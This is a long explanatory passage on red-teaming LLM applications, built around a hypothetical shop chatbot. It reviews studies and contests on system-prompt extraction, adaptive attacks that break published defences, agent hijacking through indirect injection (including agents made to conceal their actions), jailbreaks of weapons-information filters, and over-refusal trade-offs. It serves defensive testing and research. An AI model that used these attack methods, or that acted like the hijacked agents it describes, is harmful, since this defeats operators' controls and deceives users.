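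Some of the most useful tests bypass the model. OWASP recommends sending forged requests straight to the software that controls a tool. If the refund function pays out £25 when a tester calls it directly, the shop's refund limit exists only in the system prompt.

Microsoft suggests keeping records in a shared spreadsheet with the date, the input, the output and an identifier for reproducing the exchange. For an application with tools, the log should also include the tool calls and the versions of the model and system prompt, or the developers may be unable to reproduce the problem. The shop's own logs are also worth checking, since OWASP wants testers to find out whether the owner's monitoring detects an attack, including a long series of attempts each too minor to trigger an alarm.

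### How many tries are enough

Suppose one attack gets the bot to make a forbidden refund 2 per cent of the time. A tester who tries it once will probably record a pass. If the tries are independent, 100 of them give about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100). OWASP uses 15 attempts as an example when it explains how to set a threshold, but 15 tries would give only a 26 per cent chance of seeing this attack work.

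The same arithmetic limits what the shop can conclude from a clean result. If an attack fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate may still be above zero. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the success rate p at which 100 consecutive failures would have a 5 per cent chance, so (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 and p is about 3 per cent. An attack with that success rate would have a 95 per cent chance of working at least once in the next hundred tries. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tries, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 consecutive failures. Running that many tries costs money, and the traffic may bother the cloud host.

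It is often cheaper to limit the number of tries an attacker gets. If the shop cuts off an account after five suspicious messages, the attack that works on 2 per cent of tries has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on that account. The testers should then check how easily one person can open 20 accounts.

Real attacks don't follow the formula exactly. For NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) planted instructions in simulated emails and files to hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. CAISI used five malicious tasks and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent for a single attempt to 80 per cent after repeated attempts.

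Repeating attacks helped, but less than it would have if every attack had an independent 57 per cent chance of success on each try. In that case, nearly all of them would have succeeded within 25 tries. Some attacks must therefore have failed almost every time, while others worked readily. The shop may learn less from the hundredth repetition of one attack than from the first try of a different one.

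The upper bound also applies only to the attack that the testers tried. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the same model and tested them on tasks that they had not used during development. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest existing one. The model is old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. But a shop that tests only with last year's attacks could still get 3,000 clean results and be easy to attack.

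### Writing up the results

OWASP wants findings to include the steps for reproducing them and the rate at which they recur, rather than a single pass or fail. A useful entry for the kitchen shop might record that the bot requested a £25 refund in 3 of 150 tries from a new account, and that the refund function rejected all three requests. Although the model failed, the finding is minor because the shop lost nothing. The finding would be serious at the same 2 per cent rate if the function had paid even once.

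OWASP suggests four levels of severity. "Critical" is for immediate safety or security risks, "high" for significant ethical or operational effects that need a quick response, "medium" for concerns that call for a planned fix, and "low" for minor issues to track. These definitions leave most of the judgement to the owner. Averaging the success rate across all attacks would make that judgement worse, because it would obscure differences in harm. NIST contrasts an agent that sends a harmless email with one that sends out a user's largest files and deletes the originals. The second might happen less often, but it should not be averaged with the first.

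Microsoft warns readers of the report that striking examples show that a failure can happen and shouldn't be treated as a measure of how common it is. If three testers spend a week provoking the bot and collect 40 insults, the shop would still have to sample ordinary chats to find out how often the bot insults customers.

### How a cloud test differs

A plan for a network test can list the systems to test, and those to leave alone, by name and IP address. An instruction to discuss only kitchen goods can't be specified that way, so the shop has to describe the behaviour it wants and give examples of a breach. Otherwise it will end up arguing with the testers about whether a reply such as a recipe for fish stew breaks the rule.

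Ownership is also more divided in an LLM test. In a cloud test, the customer generally owns the target, but a single chat message can test limits set by the shop, the host and the developer.

A tester can often prove a conventional flaw with a single event, such as logging in as an administrator without the password. OWASP contrasts the theft of an administrator's credentials with the behaviour of a model that is right more than 90 per cent of the time, where the tester has to separate an attack's effect from ordinary error. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that participants in the second public red-teaming exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce bad output.

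This contrast is weaker for actions and data than for speech. One forbidden refund in the payment records proves that the refund limit can fail, whatever the rate. Schellman encourages testers to go beyond finding a flaw and demonstrate its full impact within the agreed scope. That makes sense on the shop's own copy, but a cloud host may require testers to stop as soon as they prove a flaw in the host's services.

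The output of a cloud test, such as a list of open network ports, rarely hurts anyone unless somebody uses it. A chatbot's reply can itself be harmful, as in the frayed cord example, and the testers' records then contain harmful material too. Microsoft suggests a content warning for reports that include such material. The shop should also decide who may read the logs and when to delete them.

The severity of a conventional flaw depends mainly on what an attacker could reach and how easily. Testers of an LLM application also have to consider the audience. OWASP advises them to ask how offensive a reply is to the people who will read it, whether dangerous information is easy to find elsewhere, and whether a price the bot quotes could bind the company. For agents, they should also ask how far the system acts alone, whether the effect persists into later sessions, whether it spreads to other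 agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. A refund to a closed account, for example, would be hard to reverse. OWASP also cautions against dismissing a severe outcome just because it was rare in testing.

The difference is probably greatest after the repair. If a programmer adds the £20 limit to the refund function, testers can check that the rule works with a few direct requests around the limit. But if the shop tries to stop the 2 per cent attack by rewording the system prompt, the attack could still fail 100 times in a row by chance. The probability of that is 13 per cent even if the new wording does nothing. It takes about 150 failed attempts in a row to bring the probability below 5 per cent, and a rephrased attack might still get through. The result may also no longer hold once the developer updates the model or the shop adds a page to its help section, so OWASP recommends running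 the tests regularly, and at least before each deployment.

### What stays the same

A chatbot test still includes much ordinary security work. Schellman reminds its clients that conventional web flaws still matter when a company adds AI to an existing application. CREST requires firms seeking its AI accreditation to hold its penetration-testing accreditation or apply for both together. OWASP considers AI red-teaming of limited value to an organisation that lacks basic secure software development practices.

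To test access control, OWASP tells testers to query the document search directly with different users' credentials. If the search returns another user's order, the application fails the test even if the chatbot doesn't show it, because the search has already released a record that the user isn't allowed to see. Testers should also delete or restrict a document and check that it disappears from the search index and any stored copies. These are old database problems, and a tester who only types into the chat window will miss most of them.

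The connections between the model and other software may be weaker than the model itself. The British testing firm MDSec writes in *Large Language Models* that these connections are often new and barely tested. Their programmers may have assumed that only internal systems would call them, but a customer can now reach them through the bot. OWASP similarly says that the attacks on Microsoft's Copilot that researchers presented in 2024 mostly exploited loose search permissions and did not depend on flaws in the model.

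Secrets need as much care in an LLM application as in any other system. Without sending the bot a message, a reviewer can check that the refund function's access key is not in the prompt and that the key allows only small refunds. It makes sense for the shop to have this checked before it pays for thousands of jailbreak attempts.

### Is it red-teaming at all?

In computer security, a red team usually imitates a particular enemy and pursues a goal across a whole organisation, while the defenders try to catch it. Much of what companies call AI red-teaming consists of typing provocative messages into a chatbot. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* reports that some experts consider this closer to stress-testing software. AI red-teaming also tends to focus more on safety, meaning harm from misuse or malfunction, than on defence against malicious attackers.

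Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed to a search for flaws in individual models, so testers overlook the people and systems around those models. *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, written by a tool builder, argues that the industry uses the term for almost any adversarial test because it carries credibility from cybersecurity. The writer admits to having marketed automated tools under that name.

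This complaint has some support in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 22 practitioners who design or use collections of test prompts. Some treated red-teaming as exploration and others as classification, sorting outputs into harmful and harmless, and their professional backgrounds influenced which approach they took. The researchers concluded that practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user was. Twenty-two interviews can't establish how common each approach is, but they do show that two competent people could accept the same job and carry out quite different tests.

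Defenders of red-teaming reply that its purpose is exploration. NVIDIA, which uses human red-teaming when deciding whether to release its models, says the activity aims for novelty rather than repeatability and complements automated tests. Microsoft likewise tells customers that red-teaming identifies harms but cannot replace systematic measurement. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* still describes it as an important tool for finding safety and security risks.

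The reply is convincing about the lack of repeatability, since nobody can write a repeatable test for a failure they haven't imagined. It is less convincing about goals, because explorers can still agree on who they are imitating, what counts as harm and what the owner will do with the findings. Measurement is also unsettled. MeriTalk reported that CAISI was still asking companies in January 2026 how they measure and improve the security of AI agents.

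The kitchen shop can avoid most of the dispute by leaving the word out of its contract. It could buy two days of open exploration, with notes but no score, and then a scored test of the refund limit and of leaks between accounts. If the testers find nothing in the first two days, the shop should ask what they tried.

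## What controlled experiments show about system prompts as a boundary

If the kitchen shop's bot outputs what looks like its system prompt, a tester who has never seen the original can't tell whether the text is real, because a language model can generate a convincing fake. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing the prompt themselves and then trying to extract it. They can also run the same test on many models, or on one model before and after a change.

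Experiments since 2023 support the advice not to use a system prompt as a security control. Most models will reveal a secret in their system prompt to someone who keeps trying. The strongest models of autumn 2026 resist such attempts much better than their predecessors, but researchers have repeatedly broken defences that looked nearly perfect in their first tests.

### Extracting a known prompt

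In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) took hundreds of prompts from three public collections and gave them to 11 models, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, as hidden prompts. For each prompt, they sent up to 105 requests for the hidden text, each in a fresh conversation. To save money, they sent GPT-4 only the 15 requests that had worked best in development. A small separate model then compared the replies and picked the one most likely to match the hidden prompt. They reasoned that a model is less likely to invent the same text several times.

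A guess counted as an exact match if it contained every sentence of the true prompt word for word. It counted as an approximate match if it contained at least 90 per cent of the prompt's tokens in the right order, with gaps allowed. On GPT-4, 63.3 per cent of guesses matched exactly and 86.0 per cent approximately.

The choice of measure could almost reverse a model's ranking. The open model Vicuna 1.5 13B was the hardest of the 11 to extract a prompt from by the exact measure, at 42.5 per cent, but the third easiest by the approximate measure, at 94.2 per cent.

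Nobody had told these models to keep their prompts private, so the figures measure how readily a model repeats unprotected text. Zhang and colleagues also tried to extract prompts from products whose owners wanted them kept secret, but they usually had no original prompt to check the results against. Claude 3 was an exception, because an Anthropic employee had published a version of its prompt. The recovered text was close to that version but lacked three sentences and had an extra one. The same text came back in several languages, so they thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime.

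They then tested an output filter that returned nothing if a reply shared five consecutive words with the prompt. It completely stopped the original attack on the three models they tried, including GPT-4. When they changed the attack to make the model disguise its reply, they still recovered between 68 and 80 per cent of prompts from the largest Llama 2 model, depending on the collection of prompts. They recovered almost none from Alpaca-7B, a much smaller model that could not follow the instructions for the disguise. This kind of filter may therefore become less effective as models become more capable.

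Later researchers automated the search for extraction requests, and one group built a benchmark with 14 categories of strategy, according to the review in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026).

### Training a model to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties. To fix this in the model itself, they proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then text from tools such as a web search.

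The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with those above it. A customer can ask a shop's bot to reply in Spanish, but should not be able to make it write poetry. To teach compatible instructions, the researchers split a request into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if it could not proceed.

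The researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the hierarchy examples and compared it with a version that had the same training without them. The examples improved resistance to system-prompt extraction by 63 per cent, with a leak defined as a reply containing more than half of the prompt's words. The researchers had deliberately left some attacks out of the training, including jailbreaks and attempts to extract passwords. Resistance to those rose by up to 34 per cent, so the training generalised beyond the attacks it covered.

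Writing the hierarchy into the system prompt of a model that hadn't been trained to follow it worked far less well than training. The shop therefore can't get the same protection by adding a paragraph about priorities to its own prompt.

The trained model refused harmless requests more often in two tests. One consisted of reasonable questions about the system prompt, such as whether the bot can search the web. The other used harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. OpenAI had designed both tests to provoke these refusals and expected little effect in ordinary use.

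Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off more precisely in a follow-up, *IH-Challenge*. They trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning while another model kept generating new attacks on it. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Some training tasks used requests that looked forbidden but were allowed, such as asking for a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential.

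When the researchers left those tasks out, average robustness rose slightly further, to 95.7 per cent. But the score on tests for needless refusal fell from 95.0 to 83.1 per cent, and the helpfulness score from 77.3 to 61.3. A buyer comparing only robustness would therefore have chosen the less helpful version. Even with the extra tasks, the model's win rate in ordinary chats against an older OpenAI model dropped from 71 to 66 per cent.

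### Why fixed test sets made defences look strong

Most developers test their defences against a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

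The researchers automated their attacks with a program that repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and used the promising ones to produce the next batch. For each defence, they chose the version of this loop that seemed most likely to work. They also ran a contest for human attackers.

| Kind of defence | Examples | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra prompting that marks or repeats trusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
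| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against 2% for fixed attacks |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate filters that look for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate filters that look for attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker does not know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

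Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why the fixed tests misled people. The collections of test attacks are small, and developers often use similar attacks when designing or training a defence, so the defence can learn to recognise those examples without learning what they have in common. Attackers can also try attacks that are in no collection. A defence that scores almost perfectly on a public test set is often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

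The retest favoured the attacker. The researchers did not limit computing power much, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it took. When testing filters, they also gave the attacking program the filter's confidence score, whereas someone using the kitchen shop's chat page would normally see only the reply. The percentages therefore don't reliably predict how often the shop's filter would fail, and the researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the shop should ask anyone selling it a filter whether the attacks used to test it could adapt to the filter.

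### GPT-Red

OpenAI tried to include adaptive attacks in training. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) described a model trained to find prompt injections that OpenAI could use to test and strengthen its products. They call its training the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. In the indirect injection tasks, it could change one piece of untrusted material in a defender's task, such as a search result or an email, and try drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. It earned a reward if the attack worked within the rules, and the defender earned one for resisting and finishing its original task. As each side improved, the other got harder practice. Early runs with a single defender tended to produce one narrow style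 of attack, so OpenAI used many defenders.

GPT-Red found working attacks on all the earlier GPT-5 models, and in scenarios from a public contest it succeeded more often than the human contestants had. OpenAI also tested it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine business in its office, after GPT-Red had practised on a simulation. GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item to the minimum allowed price of $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. A minimum price closer to cost would have limited part of the damage. The kitchen shop faces similar risks.

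OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of its attacks on GPT-5.6. For one class of direct injection, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2 per cent in GPT-5.1 to 95.9 per cent in GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.1 to follow the instruction hierarchy, but that training gave almost no protection against this new class.

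The improvement is large, but in most of these tests the attacker was GPT-Red, which was also the source of the training data, so a model trained against it should do well. OpenAI withheld some material from training, including whole datasets and the strongest attacks, and on these harder tests GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks. It also resisted every attack in a set written by human contestants, but that set was fixed. OpenAI says that robustness "remains far from solved" and that GPT-Red has had less training on long conversations and on jailbreaks for harmful content.

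### The models of late 2026

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), from a Brazilian university, is the broadest recent count of leaks. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini took 363 models from the 6 October catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers. They put the same random 16-character code in every model's system prompt, with an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to extract the code.

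It succeeded with 296 models, or 82 per cent. Another 50 did not reveal the code, and 17 were unusable, for instance because they produced only audio. Most of the leaks took little ingenuity, since techniques the researchers had ready at the start worked on 234 of the 296 models. The agent, working alone, got the code from another 59 in about five and a half hours. It ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also leaked the code when tested.

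The 50 models that did not leak the code include most of the leading models of the time, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.7. The team made about 2,700 more attempts late in the campaign, mostly on these models, and got one more leak. This is good evidence of improvement, though newer models were not always safer. GPT-5 did not leak the code, but its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all did.

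In January 2026, *Just Ask* had reported extracting system prompts from all 41 models it tested. Simple techniques were enough in 86 per cent of the successful extractions, and only the leading closed models needed more elaborate ones. The two studies can't be compared directly, because they tested different models and defined success differently. Serpa and colleagues required the recovery of one exact code, while *Just Ask* aimed at the general instructions in a prompt.

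Developers publish more about injection than about leaks. According to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. If these are shares of individual attacks, about one in 35 indirect attacks worked, compared with one in 10,000 direct ones. For the kitchen shop, that would make product reviews and emails a bigger worry than the chat box. The robustness chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on fixed jailbreak tests, jailbreaks over several turns, and prompt injection, but no separate section on system-prompt leakage.

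### How scoring changes the answer

Two reasonable tests of GPT-5-Mini gave very different results. It was one of the 50 models that kept the code secret in the test by Serpa and colleagues. But when Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack it, the testers made it break its instructions in 36.2 per cent of tasks. There were 19 types of task, and many tested instructions that involved no secret, such as a ban on certain words or a required format. The testers also shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of task type and system they broke. A model can be good at keeping a code secret and still be fairly easy to manipulate into breaking its other instructions, which make up most of the shop's system prompt.

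The 36.2 per cent is a rate per task. Testers averaged 33 attempts at each task, and only 1.5 per cent of attempts worked. After the hierarchy training, the rates fell to 11.7 per cent per task and 0.4 per cent per attempt. A developer could therefore report an improvement of about 25 percentage points or about one percentage point from the same data. The rate per task is more useful to a shop that lets people keep trying, while the rate per attempt is more useful to one that cuts them off quickly.

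Exact scoring misses partial leaks. Serpa and colleagues counted a leak only if all 16 characters appeared in order in a reply, so a model that revealed half the code, or an encoded version of it, still passed. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, but decoders, which estimate a secret from a model's output, still picked up information about it. A looser rule can overcount leaks. Under the 2024 test's threshold of half the words, a reply could count as a leak without containing the one sentence that mattered.

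Results also depend on how researchers score the replies. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers can fool the models used for scoring, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. Simple programs can also score replies wrongly. In one of OpenAI's tests, the instructions banned symbols and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. GPT-5.6's one recorded failure against the human-written attacks was a grading error.

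Fixed and adaptive tests can lead to different conclusions about whether a safeguard is worth adding. Guo and colleagues added a second model to check the replies of their trained GPT-5-Mini. On fixed tests, safeguards of this kind added little or no robustness to the trained model and made it less capable. Against people who could adapt, the checker cut the attackers' success rate per task from 11.7 to 7.1 per cent. The shop faces people who can adapt, so the second result is more relevant to its decision.

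Serpa and colleagues found no leak in GPT-5.5, but OpenAI says GPT-Red "reliably breaks" its models up to and including GPT-5.5. GPT-Red mostly tried to hijack the model rather than make it leak. Still, the shop shouldn't treat a model's place among the 50 as a guarantee.

### Whether a leak matters

None of these experiments measures how much a leak would harm the kitchen shop. Serpa and colleagues note that their 16-character code is worthless as a random string, but if it were an access key, a thief could use it to run up bills on the owner's account. They also warn that a model that leaks a meaningless code might not leak a credit card number, because its training may make it more careful with data that looks sensitive.

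The models in these experiments had no tools, stored documents or customer records. A real application adds all of these, and each gives an attacker another target. It may also have protections that the experiments left out, such as a limit on messages or a payment system that rejects large refunds.

Using a model that doesn't leak secrets won't make up for a missing check either. GPT-6 Astra never leaked the code, but a shop that runs its bot on it could still lose money if the refund limit exists only in the prompt, because an attacker doesn't have to read the limit to get past it.

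## What public contests have measured

In a red-teaming contest, an organiser authorises the public to attack one target, offers prizes and publishes a rule for what counts as a win. Hundreds of people may attack the target at once, and they are likely to have more varied ideas than a small research team.

The AI Village, a community of AI security enthusiasts, ran a well-known early contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts the AI Village's challenges among the human efforts that have produced millions of attack attempts. Companies now use contests to test particular defences. Microsoft ran one on indirect prompt injection from December 2024 to February 2025, according to its *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). The resulting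 dataset, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), contains 208,095 distinct attack prompts from 839 participants.

### Anthropic's invited testers

In 2024, Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that its private jailbreak bounty now covers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic chose 405 of 800 applicants. Only about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the filters blocked them at least three times.

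Over two months, participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered. A grading program compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and passed it if it contained at least half as much relevant detail.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and only nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed on more than five. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

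The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict to sell. The most successful testers mostly exploited the grading, for example by drawing out very long answers that scored points through volume. Some of the passing answers were therefore probably of little use to a real attacker.

An apparent universal jailbreak in one report came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it against the filter, which is fair in a study of filters. But an attacker could exploit a fault in either part, so the kitchen shop should have its testers check for the same one.

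Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice building a weapon needs reliable help with most of the steps. Requiring a universal jailbreak therefore makes sense for a long and difficult process, but it would be a poor rule for the shop, which loses money the first time its bot pays a forbidden refund.

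### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the task.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a two-person team, did so in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic judged borderline universal. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

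Nobody had won Anthropic's challenge after five days, so it would have ended without a winner if the company had closed it then. The clean result from the invited testers calls for similar caution, though the two exercises used different questions and filters.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives 339 as the number of people who got past the filters on the first question. More people presumably tried and failed, so the share of all participants who won was lower than 4 out of 339.

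Each winner spent an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Even contestants who had already passed seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. On seven of the eight questions, the passing answers were less detailed on average than the unrestricted model's, although contestants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Contestants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal service it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix the weakness. But the filters it later deployed were smaller and meant to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat.

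The grader also made mistakes. Anthropic found that 0.26 per cent of submissions would have had a different outcome if graded again. With only four winners, one such error could have changed the result, so Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped at the last level.

### Later versions of the filters

Anthropic continued these tests through a bounty programme, again with eight questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the filters. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got more than five questions answered in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

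| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate filters for messages and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads each reply together with the message | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious chats to a costlier one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, which first checks the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

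Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took them 30 hours. The clearest improvement on the prototype was the low refusal rate. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the production version flagged only 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal.

The evidence that the production version is harder to beat is weaker, because it rests on one jailbreak. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, they would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The result is no evidence of improvement over the two-filter version in the third row, because at that version's rate testers would have found one or none nearly half the time.

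The zero in the third row covers only the bounty, whose participants found no universal jailbreaks in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Contests against agents

Anthropic's contestants tried to extract information. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests against agents with tools and written instructions. These agents are more like the kitchen shop's bot. The company held a large contest with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes.

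*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models. They produced more than 62,000 policy violations across 44 simulated scenarios, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour they targeted.

In one scenario, the agent acted as a medical clerk, and its system prompt prohibited it from looking up any patient except the current user. Contestants got it to fetch someone else's record.

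About 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. Measured by user session, the success rate was 12.7 per cent overall, 27.1 per cent for indirect prompt injection and 5.7 per cent for direct attacks.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. More capable models, as measured by a test of graduate-level science questions, tended to be somewhat harder to attack, with many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionately more robust. The small models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed considerably in robustness. More time to reason made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but hardly helped o3-mini.

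Gray Swan's follow-up contest in late 2025 had a stricter winning rule. In most scenarios, contestants had to hijack an agent through indirect injection and also make its final reply hide what it had done. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The link between capability and robustness was again weak, and with so few models it could easily have been chance, but within the Claude family the more capable models were more robust.

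Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count, although only 1 in 200 attempts against it succeeded.

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. A shop that uses a weaker model should therefore take an attack that beats a stronger one seriously, even if nobody has tried it on the shop's bot.

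### The relaunched Arena

Gray Swan has repeated the indirect injection contest several times in 2026. On 20 October, it relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with a new challenge called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI were offering $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

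Reflection AI entered its own model, Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) calls the challenge "the largest and most realistic" of its kind but gives no results. For now, that description is a claim about the contest's design, made by a sponsor with an interest in it.

The results may be hard to compare with those of earlier contests. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that contestants in the first Arena competition, in September 2024, could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Models have become much more robust since then. But attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson thinks fewer people are now able and willing to do it. A fall in the number of wins could therefore reflect fewer capable contestants as well as more robust models.

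### How contest rules authorise attacks

A contestant gets permission by registering and accepting the rules. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the page for the spring 2025 contest, lists five under the heading "Rules of Engagement":

- Each person may register only once.
- Contestants must keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the event.
- The model itself must generate most of the harmful content.
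- Contestants may not try to identify the anonymised models.
- They must write every attack by hand and submit it through the platform.

Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, a small contest with $1,000 in prizes, also required entrants to register, follow the engagement rules and submit their attacks through the platform to be eligible.

These rules do much of what a penetration tester's contract does, but the contest's design makes that easier. The medical clerk's tools were simulated, so a successful attack exposed no real patient. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the event, which implies they agreed to attacks on their models. The kitchen shop would have to get such consent itself.

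Software judged each contest submission immediately, and contestants who disagreed with the result could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes. A shop and its testing firm would have to agree on who would settle their disputes.

A target that is an agent may act outside the test. Kahn reports that Gray Swan runs agents in sandboxes, has outsiders check whether an agent could escape, and monitors their actions. A human participant must stay in charge of each agent. Anyone who ignores an agent that is doing things it shouldn't is barred from that contest and future ones. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements.

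A contest's permission covers only its own targets, so winning against a simulated shopping agent doesn't give someone permission to try the same attack on the kitchen shop's bot.

Organisers limit what they publish too. After the late 2025 contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to the two government institutes. It published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. Withholding the rest keeps criminals from getting attacks that work, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking most of the wins.

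### Why a count of wins is not a failure rate

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes the main case for contests, which is that people competing for a prize have to find attacks that work now, while those in a fixed test set may no longer work. For example, the universal jailbreak against Anthropic's demonstration emerged only after hundreds of thousands of chats.

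But contestants choose whether to enter and where to spend their time. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results. They found five families of attack that worked across several scenarios with little change, and four of those families each came entirely from one person. If those four people had not taken part, the models might have looked safer.

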